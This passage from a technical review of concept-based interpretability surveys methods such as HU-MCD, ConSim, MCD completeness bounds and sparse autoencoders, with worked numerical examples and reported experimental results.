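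To mask the area around a segment, HU-MCD passes the mask through the layers together with the image and discards values that depend only on the masked area. The usual version of this technique pads the edge of a segment with the average colour of nearby pixels. Around a tightly cut tyre, this padding would extend the tyre's colour past its edge, and the tyre's shape would be lost. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore feed the unmasked image to the first layer and apply the mask only afterwards, which leaves a narrow band of context around the tyre. If a segment covers more than a quarter of the image, they shrink it slightly so that a piece of background doesn't reveal the outline of the object next to it. They concede that the solution isn't perfect.

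HU-MCD can still divide each segment's vector exactly, but the new masks remove MCD's guarantee that the summed relevances equal the image's logit. The network is nonlinear and processes each segment separately, so the segments' vectors, unlike those in a single feature map, need not average to the pooled activation of the whole image.

On 500 validation images from the same ten classes, accuracy fell faster when HU-MCD's concepts were deleted than when those of ACE or MCD were. In the reverse test, which starts with a masked image and restores the concepts one by one, HU-MCD did about as well as MCD or better, and ACE performed about the same as a random order. Some of HU-MCD's lead may come from its use of SAM, which often outlines a complete object. Deleting a complete object lowers accuracy sharply, as Vielhaben and colleagues had warned.

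Participants in the human study matched a highlighted concept to one of five candidates, nearly the same task as in Zhang and colleagues' study of ICE. They could choose up to three candidates or none, so 20% is only a rough estimate of the score from guessing. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded people who failed the attention checks or scored below 20%. The remaining 41 participants each answered 15 questions, five per method, giving 205 answers for each method.

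| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable, with a description not used for another concept | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity between descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity between descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

This result counts against the claim that MCD is concise. People recognised half of its concepts but could rarely tell them apart, and their descriptions of different concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same one. Grobrügge and colleagues observed that MCD's concepts within a class looked much alike. Their set-up may have made this worse, because the task needed five candidates and they made MCD return at least five concepts for every class. Some classes may naturally have fewer.

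HU-MCD also uses subspaces and did best, so the results don't show that people can't understand subspaces. The difference of 39 percentage points between HU-MCD and MCD must come from the segments, the masking or how the study displayed the concepts. SAM's segments may have been easier to recognise because it learned from outlines drawn by people. The researchers could have tested whether subspaces help by applying k-means or non-negative factorisation to the same SAM segments, with one direction per concept.

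Results from other studies don't suggest that subspaces have a large benefit over single directions. Zhang and colleagues' participants matched 74.4% of the single directions that non-negative factorisation found in a ResNet-50. Comparisons between studies are rough, though, because ACE did much better in Elisha and colleagues' similar task than it did here.

HU-MCD returned concepts that could help someone check a network. For the class "tailed frog", one concept showed human hands, presumably because many of the photographs show a person holding the frog. The concept's relevance indicates how much the network relies on the hands.

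### ConSim: predicting the classifier from its concepts

Someone may recognise every concept in an explanation and still be unable to predict the network's next output. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) test explanations by whether they help to predict a classifier's outputs. Fel and colleagues had tested CRAFT this way with people, but large comparisons with human participants are expensive. ConSim uses language models instead of people, and its 24,560 experiments with GPT-4o-mini cost about seven dollars.

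ConSim works with text classifiers, which sort short biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion. Each experiment has three steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some experiments, a list of the concepts that matter for each class. For example, it may see the five words that activate a concept most.
2. In most experiments, it then sees sample texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts that were important for each text.
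3. It predicts the classifier's output for new texts, without any explanation. The score is the share it gets right.

A language model can often work out someone's occupation from a biography without help, so Poché and colleagues ran some experiments with anonymous classes, replacing "surgeon", for instance, with "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped when the names were anonymous but made no detectable difference with the real names, probably because GPT-4o-mini solved the task on its own.

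Overall, non-negative factorisation ranked first. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. Single neurons ranked fourth, and giving no explanation ranked fifth. PCA and the closely related singular value decomposition took the last two places, so in most comparisons a PCA explanation was worse than none. In a smaller set of experiments, which also used two Gemini models, non-negative factorisation again ranked first, but PCA ranked just above no explanation.

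The ranking agrees with Zhang and colleagues' human study, where PCA also did worst. But the ConSim researchers could run non-negative factorisation only on classifiers they had fine-tuned to have positive activations, and they say there is no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. ConSim also included no method with multi-dimensional concepts, so it didn't test whether subspaces are more useful than directions.

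*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by the same first author, casts doubt on what the scores measure. The study reproduced the broad ranking with other classifiers and a newer language model. The language model was then given only the task description and the class names, with no examples or explanation, so it had no information about how the classifier behaved. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. A score of 0.7 therefore requires predicting the classifier's wrong label on at least 40% of its mistakes.

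The content of the explanations often made little difference. In one experiment with the classes "dentist", "physician" and "surgeon", a sparse autoencoder described "dentist" by words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while singular value decomposition gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Both methods led to the same average score, 0.712. Explanations helped most on a hard task where the classes were easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

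Anonymous class names create a different problem, because an explanation can reveal the real names. Poché and colleagues built a deliberately useless explanation with one concept per class, which only links each anonymous name to its class, such as Class_0 to "surgeon", and it scored higher than every real method. A high score with anonymous classes may therefore mean that the concepts reveal the class names, not that they explain how the classifier decides. This could also have affected the original ranking, since concepts with clear typical words are most likely to reveal a class. The follow-up used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may make better use of explanations. Its main recommendations are to include more of the classifier's mistakes and to add a baseline that only leaks the labels.

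### Encoders for images and text

Vision-language encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for single directions in four such models. Most of the concepts they found belonged to either images or text, and "bridges" connected the two.

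Puścian (2026), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders*, a set of slides on unfinished work, tries subspaces instead. He applies MCD separately to SigLIP's image patches and caption words, using captioned photographs with labelled boxes around people, animals and objects. He looks for six concepts at a time and measures whether image and text concepts are active in the same image–caption pairs. The correlation was 0.86 for clothing and 0.36 for people, but negative for animals (−0.24), scenes (−0.35) and vehicles (−0.47). Clothing concepts may match well because a phrase like "red jacket" describes what is visible.

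Some of the image concepts were surprisingly precise. In one photograph, separate concepts covered a dog and its leash. The relevances were harder to interpret. For a picture of an excavator, two concepts contributed 132 and 129 to the score and two others contributed −89 and −75, but the map did not show a coherent vehicle.

The method of calculation may be partly responsible. Puścian projects each vector onto every subspace separately, which gives an exact split only if the subspaces are orthogonal. He says MCD requires orthogonality, but it only requires the subspaces to be independent. If his subspaces are not orthogonal, the contributions may not add up to the score.

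SigLIP also has no class weights for a category such as "vehicle", so Puścian trains a separate linear classifier to recognise the patches inside the labelled boxes. The relevances therefore depend on both this classifier and the encoder. In one picture of a cyclist, the concept that raised the "vehicle" score most covered the rider and the ground instead of the bicycle. The classifier may have learned to look for people on vehicles, so this result may not reflect how SigLIP represents vehicles.

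## What completeness guarantees cover and what they leave open

"Complete" can mean that the relevances add up to the logit, that the concept values contain enough information to recover the output, or that the concepts can reconstruct the activations. In a September 2026 preprint, Kůr and colleagues describe most discovery methods in common terms and prove how these properties are related. The proofs are short and correct, but they guarantee less than the word "complete" suggests.

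### Encoders, decoders and four errors

The framework treats a concept method as an encoder E, which turns an activation into concept values, followed by a decoder D, which rebuilds the activation from those values. In ICE, for example, the encoder finds the scores, and the decoder multiplies them by the concept vectors and adds the results. A concept value can itself be a vector, so the framework includes MCD, whose encoder splits an activation into one part per subspace and whose decoder adds the parts together. TCAV and concept activation regions have no decoder, so the guarantees do not apply to them directly.

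In the four-channel example used for MCD, concept A is the plane of the first two axes and concept B is the line along (0, 1, 1, 0). The activation is (3, 2, 1, 2), the class weights are (1, 2, 1, −1), and the logit is 6. A method that keeps A and B but drops the remainder rebuilds the activation as (3, 2, 1, 0), which gives a logit of 8.

Kůr and colleagues define four errors. Each is a root mean square over images, but a single image is enough to show three of them:

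- **Reconstruction error** is the distance between the original and the rebuilt activation, here 2.
- **Fidelity error** is the difference between the original output and the output computed from the rebuilt activation, here also 2.
- **Attribution error** is the difference between the original output and the sum of the relevances plus a fixed baseline. The relevances of A and B are 5 and 3 and the baseline is 0, so this error is 2 as well.
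- **Model completeness error** is the smallest error that any function could achieve when predicting the original output from the concept values.

Model completeness error can be lower than fidelity error because the function may rely on regularities in the data. Suppose that the fourth channel is always twice the third. The values of A and B determine the first three channels, so a function that computes the first channel plus twice the second minus the third always gives the correct logit. For this image it returns 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. The model completeness error is zero, although the rebuilt activation still gives a logit of 8.

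Allowing any function makes it too easy to bring this error to zero on a finite set of images. If no two images have exactly the same concept values, a lookup table can return the correct output for each of them. Even one random direction would then usually have a model completeness error of zero. The error becomes informative when the function has to work on new images, which is how Kůr and colleagues estimate it in their experiments.

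### Why reconstruction error limits the others

The main result is a chain of two inequalities:

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The left inequality follows from the definitions. The decoder followed by the prediction head is a function from concept values to outputs, and its error is the fidelity error, so the best such function has an error of at most the fidelity error.

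The right-hand inequality depends on L, the Lipschitz constant of the prediction head. If two activations are a distance d apart, their outputs differ by at most L × d. The inequality follows from applying this bound to the original and rebuilt activations of each image, squaring both sides, averaging over the images and taking the square root.

For a single logit and a linear head, L is the length of the class weight vector. In the example, L is √7 ≈ 2.65, so a reconstruction error of 2 could change the logit by up to 5.3. The actual change is only 2, because the remainder (0, 0, 0, 2) does not point in the same direction as the weights. For a head with several layers, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but it may be much larger than necessary.

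If the reconstruction is perfect, all three errors in the chain are zero for any head. Otherwise, the chain only sets an upper limit and does not rank methods. It is therefore consistent with Bhusal and colleagues' finding that ICE had the lowest reconstruction error of three methods but changed the class probabilities the most.

### When three ways of assigning relevance agree

The requirement that contributions add up is older than most concept methods. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, whose pixel attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) reports that researchers have called this property "completeness", "summation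 to delta" and "efficiency".

Kůr and colleagues apply the same idea to concept values. Their baseline is the output of the decoded head, meaning the decoder followed by the prediction head, when all concept values are zero. They compare three rules for calculating a concept's relevance:

- **Insertion** starts from the baseline, adds one concept and records how much the output rises.
- **Occlusion** starts with all concepts, removes one and records how much the output falls.
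- **Gradient-times-input** multiplies each coordinate of the concept value by the output's sensitivity to it and adds the products.

The rules agree if the decoded head is affine, which means that its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the concept values:

output = b + a₁ · v₁ + … + aₖ · vₖ.

Insertion gives (b + aᵢ · vᵢ) − b, which is aᵢ · vᵢ. Occlusion subtracts two outputs that differ only in this term, so it also gives aᵢ · vᵢ. The gradient-based rule gives the same result because the gradient with respect to vᵢ is aᵢ. Adding these terms to b gives the rebuilt output exactly.

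If the remainder in the example counts as a third concept, inserting A alone gives the activation (3, 1, 0, 0) and a logit of 5. Removing A leaves (0, 1, 1, 2) and lowers the logit by 5, from 6 to 1. Ancona and colleagues help explain why the two effects match by writing occlusion as the input multiplied by its average derivative while the input grows from zero to its actual value. In an affine model the derivative is constant, so the average equals the gradient.

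The decoders of ACE, ICE, CRAFT, MCD and ordinary sparse autoencoders are all affine, even if the encoders are not. With a linear prediction head, the decoded head is affine too, and the attribution error equals the fidelity error.

The rules can disagree when the head is nonlinear. Suppose the output is the product of two concept values, "wheel" and "window", so each matters only if the other is present. With values of 2 and 3, the output is 6. Insertion gives both concepts a relevance of 0, because either one alone leaves the output at zero. Occlusion gives each a relevance of 6, because removing either one reduces the output to zero. Gradient-times-input also gives each 6. The relevances therefore add up to 0 under insertion and 12 under the other two rules, rather than to the output of 6.

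Kůr and colleagues call this discrepancy the additivity error and prove that

additivity error ≤ M × √(average of |C|⁴),

where |C| is the length of all the concept values of an image taken together. The constant M measures curvature, that is, how quickly the gradient can change as the concept values change. A function with little curvature stays close to its tangent, which is affine, and the rules nearly agree on affine functions. In the product example M is 1 and |C|² is 4 + 9 = 13, so the limit is 13 and the actual error is 6. The attribution error is at most the fidelity error plus the additivity error.

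### How tight the bounds are on a ResNet-50

Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 with 25,000 ImageNet validation images for each of three random seeds. They fitted the concepts on half the images and measured the errors on the other half. They used five methods, each with 5, 25 or 50 concepts: PCA, non-negative factorisation, k-means, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. They applied each method both to the 7 × 7 feature map after the last residual stage (the last group of convolutional layers) and to the pooled activation before the final layer. The head is affine in both cases.

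| | After the last residual stage | Before the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity error as a share of its bound | 9–11% | 25–27% |
| Reduction in error from a refitted head | 1–7% | 0–9% |

The fidelity bound assumes that the whole reconstruction error points in the direction that the class weights magnify most. In practice, the error was spread over many directions, so its effect on the output was about a quarter of the bound. At the earlier split, errors at the 49 locations also partly cancelled when the network averaged over them, so the effect was about a tenth of the bound.

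These shares hardly varied between methods or numbers of concepts, so reconstruction error was a good guide to fidelity error in this experiment, although the theorem does not require this. The experiment did not include FACE, whose training takes the predictions into account, and the two errors should diverge most for methods of that kind. The shares may also have been similar because at most 50 concepts had to cover all 1,000 classes, so much of the error probably came from features that none of the methods could represent.

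Kůr and colleagues estimated model completeness by training new heads on the concept values. The new heads reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the original head is close to the best they could find, and most of the lost information seems to be missing from the concept values. They cannot rule out that a better function exists. For k-means before the final layer, refitting made no difference, because the decoded head already predicted the average output of each cluster, and no function of the cluster label alone can do better.

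With the four affine decoders, the relevances and the baseline added up to the rebuilt logit of the predicted class with an error below 0.00002. But the rebuilt logit differed from the original by about 6, enough to multiply or divide the odds of the class by about 400 if the other logits stayed the same. The explanations were therefore additive but described a substantially different prediction. The difference between the logits would probably be smaller for ICE as its designers used it, with a separate set of concepts for each class.

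For the nonlinear decoder, the bound on the attribution error in a logit was between about 1,700 and 2,700, which is several hundred times the actual error and too loose to be informative. The additivity error was at most 0.25 for gradient-times-input, 3.5 for insertion and 4.5 for occlusion.

The theorem also does not strictly cover this decoder, because the decoder contains a ReLU layer. Its output therefore consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, and the gradient jumps from one piece to the next, which no finite M can bound. Kůr and colleagues estimated M from sampled pairs of nearby concept values. This always gives a finite number, and they acknowledge that it is only a lower bound on the true constant. The same problem arises at earlier layers of most image classifiers, because the layers after them contain ReLUs.

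The nonlinear decoder also showed that a more accurate reconstruction need not improve the relevances. As the number of concepts grew, the fidelity error fell, but the attribution error for insertion barely changed. For occlusion, the additivity error happened to cancel part of the fidelity error, so the attribution error was the smaller of the two.

### Any subspace adds up

Vielhaben and colleagues write that MCD's concepts are "guaranteed to rely on the actual model reasoning via the completeness relation". The relation is exact, but it holds for any subspace, even a random direction, as long as the explanation includes the remainder. If the fourth axis is the only concept in the four-channel example, it contributes −2 and the remainder contributes 8, so the sum is still 6. Vielhaben and colleagues say in a footnote that their relevances satisfy the Shapley properties "trivially", because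 the model they explain is linear and additive.

The relevances can sum exactly to the output's difference from the baseline even when the head is nonlinear. Fel and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to concept values, which distributes the whole difference among the concepts by design. In the product example, it gives "wheel" and "window" 3 each. But an exact sum does not mean that the relevances show how the network would respond to a change.

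*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what users can infer from attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that, in a model without interactions, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. The result applies to a user who sees the attributions for one input and has to decide, for example, whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. If the possible models are varied enough, as neural networks usually are, no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

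Completeness does not determine how a small change in a concept affects the output. Suppose an explanation uses a single concept, with a value of 2 and a baseline of 0. In one network, the output rises steadily from 0 to 4 as the value goes from 0 to 2. In another, it rises to 6 at a value of 1 and then falls to 4. Completeness requires the concept's relevance to be 4 in both, but increasing the value slightly above 2 raises the output of the first network and lowers that of the second. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the effect of such a change directly by running the model many times.

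Linear models are an exception, so deleting a concept at the last layer still lowers the logit by exactly that concept's relevance. Fel and colleagues also found that concept importance in a ResNet-50 became more faithful towards the end of the network. But users usually want to know what happens when the picture changes. Painting over a van's wheels may change several concepts at once, and its effect passes through all the nonlinear layers of the feature extractor, so the completeness relation doesn't guarantee that the logit will fall by the relevance of "wheel".

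### Completeness measures can disagree

The weight-based completeness score η of Vielhaben and colleagues depends only on the class weights and the concepts, whereas the error measures of Kůr and colleagues also depend on which activations occur. The following cases all use concepts A and B, which span the first three channels. "At random" means both values are equally common and independent of the other channels.

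| Class weights | Fourth channel | Reconstruction error | Fidelity error | Model completeness error | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1, −6) | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| (1, 2, 1, 0) | 0 or 4 at random | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 1, −1) | 0 or 4, always twice the third | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.86 |
| (1, 2, 1, −1) | 0 or 4 at random | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.86 |
| (1, 2, 1, −0.1) | 0 or 100 at random | 71 | 7.1 | 5 | 0.998 |

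In the top row, η is only 1/7 because most of the weight vector's squared length lies in the fourth channel. Since that channel is always zero, the concepts recover every logit exactly. In the bottom row, η is almost 1, but the fourth channel varies so much that the logit recovered from the concepts is off by 10 for half of the images.

The second row shows why a large reconstruction error can be harmless. The two rows with an η of 0.86 differ only in whether the fourth channel is predictable from the third, and model completeness error is the only measure that distinguishes them. Allowing for the correlation between the channels makes sense if a user wants to know what information the concepts preserve. But if the network uses the fourth channel, an explanation without it leaves out part of the computation, and fidelity error reflects this.

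Yeh and colleagues' accuracy-based score can conflict with all of these measures because it depends on the correct labels. If a reconstruction raised every class's logit by 10, the fidelity error would be large, but the network's predictions, and therefore its accuracy, would stay the same. Saying that concepts are "90% complete" therefore has no clear meaning without the name of the measure.

### Logits add up, but probabilities do not

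Users usually see probabilities, which a network computes from the logits with the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum of these powers over all classes. This step is nonlinear, so relevances that add up to a logit do not add up to the corresponding probability.

The concepts in the example explain the logit exactly, but their relevances may not add up to the class probability. Suppose the class has only one rival, whose logit stays at 4. The logit of 6 then gives a probability of 0.88. Removing A lowers the logit to 1 and the probability to 0.05, so occlusion gives A a relevance of 0.83. B gets 0.61 and the remainder −0.10. Together with the baseline of 0.02, these add up to 1.36, which is too large to be a probability. Insertion gives a total of 0.97, which also differs from 0.88.

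Staying with logits creates a different problem, because many sets of logits lead to the same probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function to every logit can change the logits' gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering VGG19, an older image classifier, so that every logit depends strongly on one corner of the last feature map. The alteration changes attributions based on the logits but leaves the class probabilities the same.

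Concept relevances have the same weakness. Adding (0, 0, 0, 5) to the weights of every class in the four-channel example raises all logits by 10 and leaves all probabilities unchanged. But the remainder's relevance goes from −2 to 8, so it now appears to be evidence for the class rather than against it. The value of η also falls, from 0.86 to 0.27.

Such large shifts are unlikely in an ordinary network, because training usually penalises large weights, which favours weights that average to zero over the classes. The ambiguity does not arise in a network like ResNet50v2, whose training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. For other networks, it is safer to explain the difference between two logits, such as "police van" minus "minibus". Anything added equally to both logits cancels, the relevances still add up at the last layer, and the difference determines how many times more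 probable one class is than the other.

### None of the errors measures meaning

An explanation can have zero for all four errors without helping anyone understand the network. For example, a user could declare the entire activation space to be a single concept called "everything", whose relevance would be the whole logit apart from the bias. Treating each of the 2,048 channels as a concept would also make all four errors zero.

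With a linear head, replacing "mouth" and "eyes" with their hard-to-read sum and difference would not change any of the four errors either. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not show that people can read the concepts, which requires a separate evaluation. For example, MCD's relevances add up exactly, but participants in the HU-MCD study could rarely tell MCD's concepts apart.

### What a reported remainder can reveal

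A defender of completeness guarantees can reply that an exact sum is still useful if the explanation shows the remainder. When someone names only the fourth axis, the reader sees −2 for the concept and 8 for the remainder, so the poor choice of concept is obvious. The reader could not tell this from a list of TCAV scores.

This seems to be the strongest practical argument for completeness relations, and it does not depend on subspaces. Any method with a decoder can report the difference between the original and rebuilt logits for each image. In the ResNet-50 experiment, this would have shown users that the explanations missed the predicted class's logit by about 6, which they could not see from the exact sums.

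However, a small remainder is weaker evidence than a large one. Two unnamed features could contribute 4 and −4, giving a remainder of zero even though both affect the prediction. MCD's heatmap of the remainder can reveal this if the features appear in different places, but not if they overlap. The remainder also shrinks as the named concepts get broader, and a concept as broad as "everything" leaves no remainder. Comparing the remainder with those left by random subspaces of the same dimension would show how much of the improvement comes from the choice of concepts and how much from the number of dimensions.

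## Sparse autoencoders: single directions, grouped directions and the remainder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns a long list of concept vectors and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers mostly train SAEs on the activations of language models, which have no fixed list of classes and may use many thousands of concepts. They have also studied the remainder in unusual detail, including whether it shrinks as the list of concepts grows.

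### Encoder, decoder and loss

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give the standard encoder and decoder for an activation x, with z for the concept values and x̂ for the rebuilt activation:

z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), x̂ = W_D z + b_D.

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of W_D is its concept vector. Training adjusts both weight matrices and both biases to minimise

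‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the squared length of the remainder. The second penalises large latents and pushes most of them to exactly zero. The concept vectors have a fixed length of 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the latents small and the vectors long.

The penalty adds to the remainder. If a concept is present with strength 5 and λ is 1, the loss for that latent is (5 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 4.5. To avoid this shrinkage, TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents. JumpReLU SAEs set latents below a learned threshold to zero and penalise the number that remain, whatever their size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) still found some shrinkage in the JumpReLU SAEs it tested, whose reconstructions were about 10% too short.

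*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, uses the neutral word "latent" for these values because researchers still have to establish whether they match the model's own features.

### Why a full dictionary still leaves a remainder

ICE describes one class with perhaps 25 concept vectors in a layer of 2,048 channels. A typical SAE for GPT-2 describes all inputs with 24,576 concept vectors for 768 channels, and about 120 latents are active per token. ICE solves a fitting problem for every new image, whereas an SAE's encoder computes the latents in one step, which is faster but can select them less well.

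The remainder therefore has a different cause in an SAE than in ICE. ICE loses whatever lies outside the span of its few vectors. An SAE's vectors normally span the whole activation space, so they could rebuild any activation exactly if enough of them were active with suitable values. The reconstruction is limited by how many latents can be active and which ones the encoder selects. Suppose the concept vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). With one active latent, the best reconstruction of (3, 4, 1) is 5 times the last vector, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 1). With two, the reconstruction can be exact. The weight-based completeness score of Vielhaben and colleagues would be 1 in both cases, because it depends only on the span of the concept vectors.

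A limit on active latents mainly affects information that the network spreads over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves this for an idealised dictionary of orthogonal vectors. A signal along one direction needs few active latents. If a signal is spread evenly over n directions, K active latents capture at most about K log(n)/n of it. For 50 latents and 2,000 directions, that is roughly a fifth, and the share tends to zero as n grows.

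### What the reconstruction costs the model

To see whether the remainder matters, researchers replace a layer's activations with their reconstructions and let the model continue. They then measure its cross-entropy loss, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The usual score, loss recovered, compares this with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

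loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

If the original loss is 2, and it rises to 12 when the activations are replaced with zeros and to 2.3 when they are replaced with the reconstruction, the score is (12 − 2.3)/(12 − 2) = 97%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) argues that zeros damage a model so badly that even a poor explanation scores well. The paper instead converts the loss into the amount of training compute that would produce it. With an SAE of 16 million latents inserted into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so this doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of what GPT-4 does, but the gap is still considerable for such a large dictionary.

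Reconstruction figures for vision models vary widely. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 8,192 latents explained 99.78% of the variance in 768-channel image-patch activations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) used the same number of latents on several image encoders. For the base versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP2, the residual was 0.39 and 0.34 with 32 latents active at once, falling to 0.30 and 0.24 with 128 active. If these are lengths relative to the activations, the remainder in DINOv2 holds between 9% and 15% of the squared length.

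The aircraft SAE had a penalty on its latents but no fixed limit on how many could be active, so its 99.78% is hard to compare with the other figures. A reconstruction score means little without the number of active latents, and it can mislead even with that number. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary that stores a separate vector for every activation. It could reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single latent, but it would explain nothing.

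### What the remainder contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested whether the remainder is predictable from the original activation. They fitted linear maps on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and checked them on another 97,000.

Testing whether a linear map can predict an SAE's remainder from the activation can help show where the remainder comes from. Suppose that none of the SAE's concept vectors has a component in the third channel, but the SAE rebuilds the other channels perfectly. The remainder is then always the third channel of the activation, which a linear map can predict exactly. If the remainder instead comes from the encoder switching between latents, it jumps whenever the selection changes, and no linear map can predict it exactly.

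The linear maps predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the remainder, depending on the SAE. The remainder's squared length was easier to predict, at 70–95% of its variance. Large and small SAEs reconstructed the same tokens worst.

In the middle layers, with the number of active latents fixed, the linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant over several orders of magnitude of dictionary size. In other layers, the nonlinear part declined somewhat. Engels and colleagues infer that larger dictionaries capture directions that smaller ones miss, but that scale alone may never eliminate all of the error. Earlier measurements had also suggested that the reconstruction error levels off above zero.

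The constant, nonlinear part of the remainder affects the model's performance. When the researchers added either part of the remainder back to the reconstruction, the model recovered performance roughly in proportion to the size of that part. A poor choice of latents explains little of the nonlinear part. A slower search for the best latents, with the concept vectors unchanged, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost the same.

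It is less certain that the linear and nonlinear parts differ in kind. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated test of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but small. A linear map also identifies only where in activation space the missing information lies, so it cannot show that the linear part consists of concepts a person would recognise.

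### Feature splitting and absorption

SAEs fragment concepts through feature splitting, where several latents each cover part of what may be one feature of the model. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) give two mathematical reasons for feature splitting in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*.

One is geometric. Suppose that a feature fills d dimensions but only k latents can be active for it, with k below d. If the feature's activations have length t and the error must stay below ε, the number of concept vectors grows at least in proportion to

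(t/ε)^((d − k)/k).

With one active latent, 16 evenly spaced lines can approximate a circle with an error below 10% of its radius, and 32 lines keep the error below 5%. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the error multiplies the bound on the number of vectors by 32. If d latents can be active together, d vectors are enough to represent a d-dimensional feature to any accuracy. The proof allows negative latents, which standard SAEs don't have.

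An SAE with 50 or more active latents has room for the few that the circle of weekdays needs, so this bound doesn't force it to split the circle, but the other reason still applies. Take the activation (3, 3) and the concept vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). An exact reconstruction needs two latents of 3, which add 6λ to the loss. With an extra vector halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), one latent of 4.24 gives the same reconstruction and adds only 4.24λ. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any intermediate direction lowers the average loss if activations are spread evenly in all directions, the penalty is moderate and the latents are optimal.

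Dalili and Mahdavi say that their proof does not cover TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. But in synthetic data, a tight limit on active latents also fragmented features. When they lowered the limit from 64 to 32, the number of concept vectors that carried 90% of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647, while the number for four-dimensional features stayed near 8.

Month names are a real example. In the language model Mistral 7B, the researchers selected 77 latents of an existing SAE for their response to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the total activation in this set. Someone who found one of them and labelled it "month" would miss most of the concept. They would not be able to tell this from the remainder, because splitting can make a reconstruction more accurate.

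A related fault, feature absorption, occurs when one concept implies another. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE can activate one fewer latent by including the "mammal" information in the "pig" vector. The "mammal" latent then doesn't activate for pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe latents for "starts with S" that might respond to 95% of the relevant tokens and fail on the rest for no apparent reason. The reconstruction still contains the missing information, but it comes from a different latent.

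### Subspace-aware sparse autoencoders

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, SASA, gives each concept a group of r directions. For each group k, an encoder Eₖ computes a vector of r numbers from the activation. SASA keeps the s groups whose vectors have the largest norms, sets the others to zero, and rebuilds the activation with the decoders Dₖ. All r numbers in an active group can be non-zero, because s limits only the number of groups. Moving from Monday to Tuesday can then change the numbers within one group instead of switching one latent off and another on.

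The training objective is

mean ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖\*.

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its dimensions. Penalising this sum discourages unneeded dimensions in a group. The penalty worked only partly on artificial data. Groups matched to one-dimensional features shrank from an effective 7.1 dimensions to 4.2, while those matched to eight-dimensional features kept 7.9.

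Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a single feature spread evenly in all directions of its subspace, every best solution uses one group, which spans exactly that subspace. The proof requires a group with enough directions, only one active group and a moderate penalty. It doesn't extend to activations that mix several features, where the encoder must learn to select the right groups.

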